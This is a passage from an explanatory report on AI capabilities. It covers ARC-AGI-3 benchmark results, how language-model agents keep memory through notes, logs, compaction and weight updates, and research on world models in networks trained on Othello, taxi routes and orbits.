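If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. After training, the system solves the test in several orientations, returns the answers to the original orientation and favours one that the model rates as likely in all of them. This tends to rule out answers that depend on how the grid happened to be drawn.

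The model learns something new in its weights, but systems like this usually discard the correction before the next puzzle.

#### Searching for a program

Program search, which Chollet proposed in 2019, can work without changing the model's weights, since the system only has to run candidate programs on the examples. For the falling 3, a program that moves the 3 down two rows fails on the second example, so the system can reject it. "Move to the third row" and "fall until something is in the way" both pass, so the system needs another way to choose between them, such as preferring the shorter program.

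Jeremy Berman used a language model to write the candidates. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he explains that he had the model write Python functions instead of answer grids because a system can check a function by running it on the examples but has no way to check a grid. His system produced the functions in waves and used each wave's results to decide where to direct more computation.

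Program search works to some extent without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a purely symbolic system that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. This partly supports Chollet's and Marcus's view that neural and symbolic computation work better together, although the 24% and 31.53% scores may come from different hidden puzzles. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

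#### Does learning at the test make the difference?

The history of ARC-AGI-1 suggests that test-time training helps models solve unfamiliar puzzles more than scale alone does. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on the puzzles stayed at around 34%. Scores passed 50% only later in 2024, when contest teams took up test-time training.

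A cleaner test would isolate what a system learns while working on a puzzle, and CompressARC, which won third place among the papers in the 2025 contest, comes close. It uses no pretraining or outside data and trains a new network on each puzzle alone, so its only prior knowledge comes from the network's design. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20–34% of puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Learning during the test is therefore enough for a fair number of the easier puzzles, but the harder ones seem to require a good deal of prior learning too.

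Neither method explains Astra's result. ARC Prize describes no changes to Astra's weights between moves, and Astra kept whatever it learned about a game in its context, notes and hidden reasoning.

### Were the games really unfamiliar?

The hardest objection to rule out is that models have practiced on similar puzzles. ARC Prize already suspects that training on imitations of its puzzles raised scores on the first two versions of its benchmark, and such training is easy to set up. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the process.

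The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make such practice less useful by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. They also published only 25 games, which they treat as a demonstration, not as training material. A company could still build thousands of small games with a 64-by-64 grid and no instructions, and outsiders don't know whether any company has.

The available evidence is mixed. Within ten weeks of Astra's release, Google and Anthropic both had models that scored above 97%, though only with each developer's own way of keeping state. This is what one would expect if all three companies had made models that learn better, but also if all three had prepared for a famous test. Perhaps the most suspicious result is that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting turned off, again with OpenAI's own way of keeping state. If Astra needed so little reasoning to master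 the games, they may not have been very new to it. But keeping state may have partly replaced reasoning, so this is only a hint.

The contest result also leaves the question open, because teams set out to build systems for exactly the kind of game the contest uses. Tufa Labs' system scored 72.56% on a separate private set of 55 games. ARC Prize guards this set more tightly than the games it uses to test commercial models, so the system is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. The score shows that an open system can handle new examples of a familiar kind of task, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

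#### Games without chance

All the games are deterministic, so learning from them takes unusually few actions. A player can find out whether a switch opens a door by pressing it once. Suppose instead that the door opened by itself half the time, and that a working switch raised this to 80%. A player who started with no idea whether the switch worked would then need roughly 16 presses, on average, to become 95% sure that it did.

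The games being deterministic doesn't make the comparison with Astra unfair, because people played the same ones. But a nurse learning which patients need watching, or a new manager learning which suppliers are reliable, has to learn from cases where the same signs don't always lead to the same outcome. The number of moves a model needs in ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show whether it would learn those jobs from as few cases as a person does.

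#### What the moves cost

The best Astra run, which used OpenAI's own way of keeping state, cost about $340 per game, against about $13 for each game a person attempted. The gap is smaller per completed game, because people often failed. If they complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each completed game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. That makes Astra about ten times as expensive, or less if people do worse on the harder private games. ARC Prize also priced the human brain's energy as electricity, at 0.067 cents per game. Astra looks far worse by that measure, but the comparison is hardly fair because a price charged to customers covers much more than electricity.

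The cost objection is probably temporary. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. If the cost of playing the games falls by even a tenth of that factor, or about 39-fold, testing a machine will cost about a quarter as much as testing a person.

### Efficient in one game, wasteful over a lifetime

Astra needed few moves to learn each game, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count what a model learned before it started playing. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. A typical pretraining run uses 30 trillion tokens, which hold over 200,000 times as much language. A model can therefore learn a new game very efficiently and still be very inefficient when its pretraining is counted.

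Whether lifetime data matters depends on the purpose. Chollet's definition barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. But lifetime data is the relevant measure for somebody who wants a robot to learn a trade that few people have filmed, or a model to speak a language with few written records, because they can't supply trillions of examples first.

Researchers have trained language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters in speech. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, allows at most 100 million words. Its better entries can usually tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, so a model can learn much of grammar from that amount of text. But they are far from able to hold a conversation as a twelve-year-old can. A child also learns by seeing, touching and talking back, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it isn't obvious how much of the difference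 this explains.

The ARC puzzles can also be used to study systems that start from almost nothing, which is why Mithil Vakde chose them. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the public data contains only about a thousand puzzles, nearly all with different rules. He trained a small network from scratch on these puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights that won the 2025 paper prize, did about as well, with 45% and 8%.

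The 76-million-weight system of 2026 scored more than four times as high on ARC-AGI-2, so small models have clearly improved. It is harder to say whether they have become more efficient with data. The system was trained from scratch, meaning that it didn't start from an existing language model, but its training set could still be large because a team can generate as many practice puzzles as it likes. Vakde's comparisons exclude systems that use a lot of artificial data, and anyone measuring data efficiency has to do something similar.

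These small systems are also very narrow. They can solve coloured grids, but they can't read a sentence about one, let alone play tu93. A ten-year-old who has never seen an ARC puzzle can do all of this after ten years of ordinary life. No published system can yet learn many kinds of task quickly without an enormous amount of training first, and the systems that need only a little training learn just one kind.

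### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In every version so far, a designer has chosen a rule and the player has to find it. In tu93, for example, the way through the maze exists before play starts. Inventing is more like designing a maze that other people would enjoy, a task with no hidden answer.

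The organisers accept that the best models can work through open mathematical problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally, citing the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs. So the gap must lie partly in deciding which problem to state. But finding a solution may also require invention. An internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT that most experts believed could not exist, which seems to count as a new idea. ARC Prize will need to define invention in a way that either includes the algorithm, which would make the gap narrower than its name suggests, or excludes it for a good reason.

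Scoring will be difficult too. A program can count moves, but it can't easily distinguish a good new idea from a strange one. If ARC Prize uses human judges, the test becomes slower and more subjective. If it uses only results that a program can check, such as whether an invention improves some measured quantity, developers can train models on that quantity. Epoch AI used a measured result when it asked models to invent a training method, and the test was still informative, mostly because the human method had not been published when the main models were trained.

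ARC-AGI-4 could also conflict with the idea behind the series. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said it looked for tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that only a few researchers ever have, a model could fail it and still match nearly everyone. A test built on the small new ideas that ordinary people have all the time, such as a nickname or a way to fix a shelf with the wrong screws, could keep the comparison with members of the public.

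### How far the component has come

Measured by moves in a new game, the leading models have passed the test set by Chollet's foundation, and Chollet has shortened his forecast as a result. The developer's own method of keeping state accounts for part of the score but not most of it, since GPT-6.2 Astra still gets 70.3% without it. Models can therefore be said to learn closed, deterministic games efficiently, unless practice on imitations of the games explains the result. This is a serious caveat. The companies could do a lot to address it by disclosing which games they trained on, and ARC Prize could test it by releasing new games in a format that nobody has had a chance to copy. If the scores held up on those games, little doubt would remain, but if they dropped to Inkling 2 Small's current level, training data would explain most of the models' success.

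Models cannot yet learn from as little data as a child does. Small models do better on ARC-AGI-2 than they did in 2025, but that improvement is limited to one kind of puzzle. The leading models still depend on far more data than any person will ever see.

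## Whether notes, stored context and changing weights amount to persistent memory

GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. But nothing carries over from one game to the next in ARC Prize's tests, and Astra's weights stay the same throughout. A person, by contrast, would probably find a maze easier after working out a similar one the day before.

Memory during a task keeps track of work in progress, even when the record of that work no longer fits in the context window. Lasting memory keeps what a system learned during a task available after the task ends. Critics who say deep learning lacks persistent memory mostly mean lasting memory, but most of the measured progress in 2026 has been in memory during a task.

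### Keeping track of a single task

Suppose a model playing a game steps on a blue tile on move 12, and a door opens on the far side of the board. On move 300 the model reaches another closed door and should look for another blue tile. Whether it makes the connection depends on what has happened to the record of move 12.

In the simplest arrangement, the record stays in the context window until there is no more room. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's harness in July kept the latest 175,000 characters and discarded older messages. Writing out one 64-by-64 board takes 4,096 characters, so the harness could keep at most 42 boards, and the record of the blue tile would be discarded well before move 300.

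When the model writes notes for itself, the discovery survives if the model chose to record it at the time. One of Astra's shorthand notes that ARC Prize published reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, three planned changes to two coloured mechanisms.

Another way is to retain the model's hidden reasoning. If the harness discards that reasoning, the model has a record that it stepped on the tile, but not that it did so to test whether tiles open doors. If the harness sends the reasoning back with the next request, the model can continue from its earlier idea.

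Keeping the model's earlier reasoning fills the context window faster, so developers combine it with compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter record. That record can omit hundreds of nearly identical boards and still keep an early discovery, which would be lost if the oldest messages were simply cut off. But if the record omits the tile, the model loses the discovery.

The harness can also save every board and move in a file and let the model search it. The file will then contain the tile, but the model will find it only if it runs a search.

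### ARC-AGI-3 as an experiment on memory

ARC Prize tests the same models on the same private games with two harnesses, its basic one and an adapter that keeps state using the developer's own method. The results are therefore a natural experiment on memory. Astra's two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, so the table also compares the harnesses at the same setting.

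| Model | Notes only | Retained reasoning and compaction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, best score with each harness | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

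The notes-only scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the December results. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the harness, which was presumably the adapter.

The weights and the games are the same in both columns, so the very large differences must come from how the harness handles the model's state. Keeping state also saves work, because the model doesn't have to interpret the game from scratch on every move. At the high setting, Astra's run cost $40,705 with notes only and $18,817 with the adapter. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

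OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it turned on both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model spent less time thinking before each action and was much better at following a consistent strategy when it kept its reasoning.

OpenAI and ARC Prize changed both settings at once, so neither comparison shows how much each contributed. In the July test, compaction also replaced a rule that discarded the oldest messages, so some of the gain may have come from no longer losing early moves.

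OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the drop with notes only may also come from making them work in a way they weren't trained for. A possibly related result is that, with notes only, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. Perhaps with no hidden reasoning, Astra did more of its thinking in notes that the harness kept. If so, a little hidden reasoning that disappears after each move could be worse than none.

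Fable 5.2's score drops the least when it has only notes. It may write better notes, or Anthropic may have trained it more to work from notes, and the scores don't show which. The experiment tests only memory within one game.

### A full history and the code to search it

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested keeping everything. Faisal reports that they won first place in the ARC Prize paper track for giving a model its complete history and letting the model search it with code.

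For each move, the harness adds an entry to a text file with the move number, level, attempt, score, the model's summary of its plan, the action and the resulting board. The model can search the file for a word or write code to analyse it. For example, it might look for every score change to find the moves that mattered most. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed its past actions through its own simulation of the game, compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong.

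Saving less makes a record easier to search, but it means deciding early what will matter. In the example of the blue tile, nobody could know on move 12 that there would be another door. With a full log, that decision can wait until the model needs a particular piece of information. The logs can get very long, over 320,000 lines in one game, but the model reads only a small part of them at a time.

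This study comes closer to isolating the effect of memory than ARC Prize's comparison does, because Fox and colleagues started with an ordinary coding agent and added only the log and instructions for using it. On the 25 public games, with at most 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Across three models, the gains ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points.

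They also removed other parts of the system, and the full history was of little use without tools to search and analyse it. When GPT-5.5 could read the log but couldn't search it or run code, it scored 23.1%, slightly less than the agent with a full set of tools and no log. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

Wiping the agent's notes and other saved files after every call lowered its score by about four points when it didn't have the log, but by only half a point when it did. The notes had served partly as memory, and the log made them nearly redundant. The log also made a large context window less important. When the harness compacted the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, no worse within the margin of error, while the agent without the log did worse.

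The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In m0r0, a maze in which the player controls two blocks, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In two games where the board makes the rules fairly clear, the agent did well with or without the log.

#### How much credit memory deserves in NVIDIA's system

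AVO, a coding agent from NVIDIA, scored 100% on the public games using Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test. AVO's memory carries forward earlier work, test results and reasoning, and a supervisor can direct the main agent to try something else when progress stalls. The two scores alone do not establish that memory and supervision account for the roughly 70-point difference.

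NVIDIA warns against this reading. The 30% came from a different reasoning setting and a very different test setup. A better comparison is with VISTA, a harness with a different agent, which finished the same 183 levels with the same model in 7,542 moves. AVO needed 6,624. If AVO's memory accounts for the whole difference, it saved about 12% of the moves. But the two systems also differ in how they show the board and manage context, and NVIDIA says its experiment doesn't isolate what memory contributed.

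Other simple harnesses have done about as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a minimal harness that developers also use in ordinary products. Strong models evidently need some way to keep their state in these games, but it doesn't have to be elaborate.

### Saving a fact and finding it again

The online shop's coding agent could save a note of where the shop calculates tax and find it again like this:

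1. The harness saves a note that reads "Tax is calculated in checkout.py".
2. A small neural network converts the note into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Weeks later, the developer asks where the shop works out VAT. The same network converts the question, and a search program compares it with every stored note.
4. The harness puts the closest notes into the context window, where the model reads them like any other text.

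A common measure of closeness between a question q and a note n is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity = q · n ÷ (|q| |n|)

In a made-up example where each embedding has two numbers, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the tax note is (0.6, 0.8) and a note about delivery is (1, 0). The question's similarity is 0.96 to the tax note and 0.80 to the delivery note, so the harness chooses the tax note even though that note doesn't mention VAT. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A coding agent can also search its files for words, but a search for "VAT" would miss the tax note.

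#### When a note is out of date

Now suppose a developer moves the tax calculation to billing.py. The note is now false, but the agent can't tell that from reading it. The agent may edit code in checkout.py that the shop no longer uses and then report that it has fixed the fault. Good automatic tests would catch this mistake, but they wouldn't detect that a customer who used to prefer phone calls now prefers email.

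A dated log entry stays true when code moves. "On March 3, the tax calculation was in checkout.py" is still correct after the move, whereas "Tax is calculated in checkout.py" is not. The agent still has to look for a newer entry, and there may not be one if a person moved the code without telling the agent.

Notes can also mislead an agent if they were wrong when written. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to copy what they did in a similar stored case. If that case contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it and then save the new mistake. Keeping everything can therefore make an agent worse, unless something checks the records or the agent treats them as evidence rather than instructions.

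Rewriting notes to keep them tidy can lose useful information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes an agent that kept its lessons in one document and had a model rewrite the whole document as it learned. At one point the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no lessons at all. To avoid this, the researchers added and edited separate entries instead of rewriting everything. Current models may write better summaries, but any system that replaces its only copy runs the same risk.

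### Do agents get better with experience?

An employee with a good memory not only retains facts but also gets better at the job. Fox and colleagues tested something like this in 2026 with NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent and a game can last more than 10,000 moves. Each agent played "lifetimes" of five games in a row, and the log carried over from one game to the next. Each game's score is based on how often human players who get to the point the agent reached go on to win. The researchers recorded the best score so far in each lifetime.

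| Model | Lifetimes with each setup | Best of five games, log carried over | Best of five games, no log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

An agent's best score over five games will usually beat its first even if it learns nothing, so the important comparison is between the two columns. In the first game, with no earlier games to draw on, the log helped only a little. By the fifth, the agents with a log had about double the score of those without. GPT-5.6 improved steadily, while Kimi K3's gains came mostly in the last two games.

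This is good evidence that an agent can use what happened in one attempt to do better in another without changing its weights. But all five games in a lifetime used the same random seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. An agent could therefore do better by remembering where things are, without becoming a better player. A sixth game in a new dungeon would help show whether its play had also improved.

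Five games of NetHack are also very different from weeks at a job. The models already knew NetHack's conventions, the rules never changed, and no one tested whether the log would mislead the agent if the stairs moved between games.

A better test might give two copies of the shop's agent the same 20 faults to fix each week for eight weeks. The faults should differ enough that neither copy could succeed by repeating an old repair. One copy would keep its memory and the other would lose it every Friday. If memory helps, the gap between their results should grow over the weeks. In the fifth week, the testers could move the tax code without saying so, to see whether the copy with a memory did worse for a while and how quickly it recovered.

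### Putting experience into the weights

A system can also learn from experience by changing its weights, as it does in training. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys something the network learned earlier.

Imagine a tiny network that predicts how many days a parcel will take to arrive. It has two weights, one for large parcels and one for parcels going abroad:

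days = w₁ × large + w₂ × abroad

The network first learns from large parcels going abroad, which take 8 days, and ends up with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 4. Then the shop trains it only on large domestic parcels, which take 2 days. "Abroad" is 0 for all of these, so training changes only w₁, which falls to 2. The network is now right about large domestic parcels, but it predicts 6 days for those going abroad.

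The network could have stored both facts, since w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 6 would get both right. It forgot the old one because training could fit the new examples without changing w₂. Replay, which mixes some of the old examples with the new ones, would solve the problem.

Each weight in a large language model contributes to many abilities, so it is hard to predict what an update will damage. Replay helps, but it requires old training data and extra computation. A developer that tests a model for safety before release would also have to repeat many of those tests after every update. These are good reasons to keep the weights fixed, even for a developer that would like its model to learn.

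#### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, describes a system called SEAL. When it has to learn the contents of a passage, it works like this:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of facts that follow from it.
2. Training on the self-edit makes a small change to the model's weights.
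3. The researchers take the passage away and ask the changed model questions about it.
4. They train the model to write more self-edits like those that led to correct answers.

Before training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, while SEAL raised it to 47.0%. The difference suggests that a model learns much more from working out what a text implies than from the text itself.

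SEAL doesn't solve forgetting, however. As the model learned more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to test which self-edits work, and experience at a job rarely provides them.

#### Titans: changing a small memory while reading

*Titans* (2024), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, adds a small memory network to a language model and changes its weights while the model reads. For each new token, the memory tries to predict one set of numbers, the value, from another, the key. The system measures the error and uses it to update the memory:

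S_t = ηS_{t−1} − θ∇ℓ_t

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

Here M_t is the memory's weights after token t, and ∇ℓ_t, which the authors call surprise, shows how the error changes with those weights. S_t is the update, η sets how much of the previous update carries over, θ sets the size of the step, and α is the share of the old memory to forget.

For example, suppose the memory has a single weight, currently 0, and the key is 1. If the value is 10, the squared error is 100 and its gradient is −20. With θ at 0.1, and leaving out carry-over and forgetting, the weight rises to 2. If the value were 0.5, the weight would rise to only 0.1. Surprising information therefore changes the memory more. To recall something later, the model passes a query through the memory network and uses the output.

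Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens in tests of finding a hidden fact. But its memory starts afresh with each new text, so it lasts only for the task, even though the weights change. Saving the changed weights could make the memory last, but the designers would then have to prevent the next text from overwriting anything important.

#### Nested Learning: several speeds of change

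In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token and the weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, fills in the steps between these extremes. The method divides the memory into several blocks that change at different speeds:

1. A fast block updates its weights after a small number of tokens.
2. Slower blocks collect errors over longer stretches and update less often.
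3. The model passes information through all the blocks, so it can use what any of them has stored.
4. If new information overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it.

A fast block might store the name of a customer in today's conversation, while a slow one might learn how the shop's customers tend to write. The idea is a sensible remedy for forgetting, though a slow block can still forget if it is trained on new examples for long enough.

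Google tested the idea in a model called Hope, which builds on Titans. Versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards, did better than standard models of a similar size on tests of language and long texts. These results don't show that the method would let a frontier model learn a job over several months, or that the model would keep its other abilities while doing so.

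#### What companies have deployed

The code editor Cursor is the clearest example of a product that learns from use by changing its model's weights. One of its models suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025, Cursor began updating that model several times a day, rewarding suggestions that users accepted. It reported that an updated model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

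Everyone who uses the editor gets the same updated model. It can learn what programmers in general find helpful, but it doesn't learn one company's code the way a new employee would. Continual learning for each customer would require separate weights, or at least a small separate correction to the shared weights, and a way to check that each version still behaves well.

Astra's notes and searchable past context do not change the model's weights, and neither do retained reasoning and compaction. All of these can make a product much more useful, but they do not show that the model has learned anything permanently.

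### Can a skill be written down?

Brockman thinks it hardly matters whether memory is stored in the weights or in a scratchpad. He is right if good notes can do everything that changed weights could. Notes are also more practical, because a user can read, correct or delete them, and keep them when a newer model replaces the old one. All of this is hard to do with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

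The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this kind of memory isn't enough. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away as soon as she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. However good the instructions become, a student who has never played can't play well just from reading them. Patel thinks people become valuable at work largely by building up context and practising, which a model with fixed weights can't do in the same way.

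The comparison is a little unfair to current models, because each new student is a beginner. A model is more like an experienced musician who is new to the band, and a page of notes can help that musician a lot. GPT-5.6's improvement at NetHack shows that a written history can help a model improve at something it already knows how to do.

Some skills can also be saved as programs. NVIDIA had AVO spend seven days improving the low-level code that runs attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. AVO tried more than 500 approaches and kept 40 versions. The result was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading alternative. AVO then adapted the code to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes. Much of what it had learned was in the code, so it could benefit from a week of work without new weights.

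Judgement is harder to save. After 5,000 conversations with the shop's customers, an agent might have 5,000 small lessons about when to apologise, when to offer a refund and when to ask another question. At 60 tokens each, they would come to 300,000 tokens, more than the roughly 250,000 that Fox and colleagues' agents could hold in context. The harness would have to choose which lessons to show, and choosing well means recognising what kind of situation the customer is in, which is a large part of the skill. Training on those conversations could let all the lessons influence every reply without a separate search.

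The eight-week test could settle this for a particular job if it included a third copy of the agent, with fixed notes but weights updated weekly by training on the same faults. If the copy with good notes did as well as the third copy on new faults, retrieval would be enough for that job. This is most likely in programming, because so much of a programmer's knowledge can go into code and tests. The gap between the two copies should be larger in work where experienced people have trouble explaining their good decisions.

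### Where each kind of memory stands

In rule-bound settings, models can now be given usable memory during a task. They pass Chollet's games when the harness retains and compacts their reasoning, and most do far worse when it doesn't. The doubt about whether developers trained on similar games also applies here. Giving models a full searchable log works too, and the evidence that memory itself makes the difference is clearest for this method.

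Agents have some lasting memory for facts and past events. They can retrieve a fact from stored text after the original context is gone, and results from NetHack show that a log of earlier attempts can improve later ones. But agents still lack a dependable way to tell which records are out of date. Marcus wants records that stay accurate as people and things change, so storage alone wouldn't satisfy him.

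An agent has lasting memory for a skill only to the extent that it can save the skill as code or clear instructions. LeCun's demand for procedural memory within a single architecture remains unmet. SEAL and Nested Learning are promising research, but neither has shown that a leading model can learn a job over months by updating its weights and still keep what it already knew.

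## World models of games, maps and other rule-bound systems

A complete record of past moves helps a player only if the player can work out from it what the next move will do. That takes a world model. If a system is in state s_t and the agent takes action a_t, the next state is

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

where T stands for the rules of the system. A world model is the agent's approximation of T. Much of the research uses games, street maps and simulated planets, because researchers know the true T in these cases and can compare.

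### A game with five cells

Here is an invented game on a grid one row high:

```
K  P  .  D  E
```

The player, P, starts in cell 2 and can move left or right. The player picks up a key by stepping on K, the door D opens only for a player with the key, and E is the exit. The state therefore consists of the player's cell and whether the player has the key.

| Present state | Action | Next state |
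|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | Left | Cell 1, key |
| Cell 3, no key | Right | Cell 3, no key |
| Cell 3, key | Right | Cell 4, key |

The last two rows have the same cell and the same action but different results, so a model that tracked only the player's cell would make wrong predictions at the door. A table of 20 entries or a program of a few lines could hold all of T for this game, and the program would need hardly any changes for a corridor of 500 cells. An agent can use either one to test moves before making any, and find that the shortest solution is one step left and four steps right.

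A network may hold a world model in its weights and internal activity, where nobody can read it directly, or an agent may write one out as notes or code. The evidence about hidden world models comes mostly from small networks that researchers trained for the purpose, while the evidence about written ones is much more recent and comes from commercial AI systems.

### Looking for a hidden model

Researchers usually look for a hidden model by probing. As a network processes a series of moves, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. To find out whether h contains information about whether the player has the key, researchers run the network on many games where they know the answer and fit a simple formula, such as "key if w · h + b > 0". If the formula also works on new games, h contains that information.

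That doesn't prove the network uses the information, so researchers also edit h, for example to remove the key, and check whether the network stops predicting moves through the door.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. Probes could still recover the position of the pieces from its internal activations, and editing this internal board could change the moves that the network predicted. Li's team needed fairly complex probes, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that simple ones work if researchers label the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of using black and white. This makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves and can use the same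 calculation on every turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them.

### Good directions from a doubtful map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest.

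Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

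They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With detours on 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 66%. Rides in its training data average about 40 tokens, so at that rate roughly a third of rides would include at least one detour. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

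#### A second look at the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the random-walk network and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. For 94% of the intersections they could test, editing the encoded position usually made the network choose the correct turn for the new position.

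The researchers concluded that the network has a good internal map but fails because it loses track of its position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their signals overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. This situation almost never occurs in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of position doesn't explain all the failures.

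This defence doesn't cover the shortest-route network, and Vafa's conclusion about it still looks right. Using the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections, and most of its streets were missing too.

The difference probably lies in the training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network learns little about what happens after one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random legal games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, so expert play may be poor training data for learning the rules.

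### Orbits without gravity

A year later Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go were almost perfect. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

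F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula they recovered was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, all of them nonsense.

A network can predict orbits without knowing about forces, however. Kepler did it by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the network had pushed it away from Newton's solution, and they made three changes:

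1. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and had to learn which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers.
2. They added noise to the positions in training, so that small errors would not build up.
3. They let the network see only the most recent positions.

The last change matters most for gravity. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

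r_{i+1} ≈ 2r_i − r_{i−1} − GM(Δt)² r_i ÷ |r_i|³

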